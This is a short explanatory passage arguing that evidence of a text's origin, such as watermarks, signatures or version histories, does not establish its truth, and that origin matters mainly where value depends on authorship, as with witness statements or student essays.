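Evidence of where a text came from does not show whether it is true. A watermark detector counts green tokens, and the green list has no connection with the facts, so a watermark would look the same on a correct birthday and an invented one. A signature can prove that a false report came from a particular newspaper, and a complete version history can show a person carefully writing something untrue.

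Under the European Commission's guidelines, a mark concerns how content was made, and a label should not affect whether the content is legal. To find out whether a statement is true, readers still have to check the sources, repeat the calculation or ask someone who knows. A proof that passes a sound mechanical check of every step is valid whether a mathematician or a chatbot wrote it.

Origin matters more when the value of a text depends on who wrote it. A witness statement is useful because the witness saw the event, and a student's essay is meant to show what the student can do. Even an accurate version written by a chatbot would not give the court a witness's account or the teacher evidence of the student's ability.
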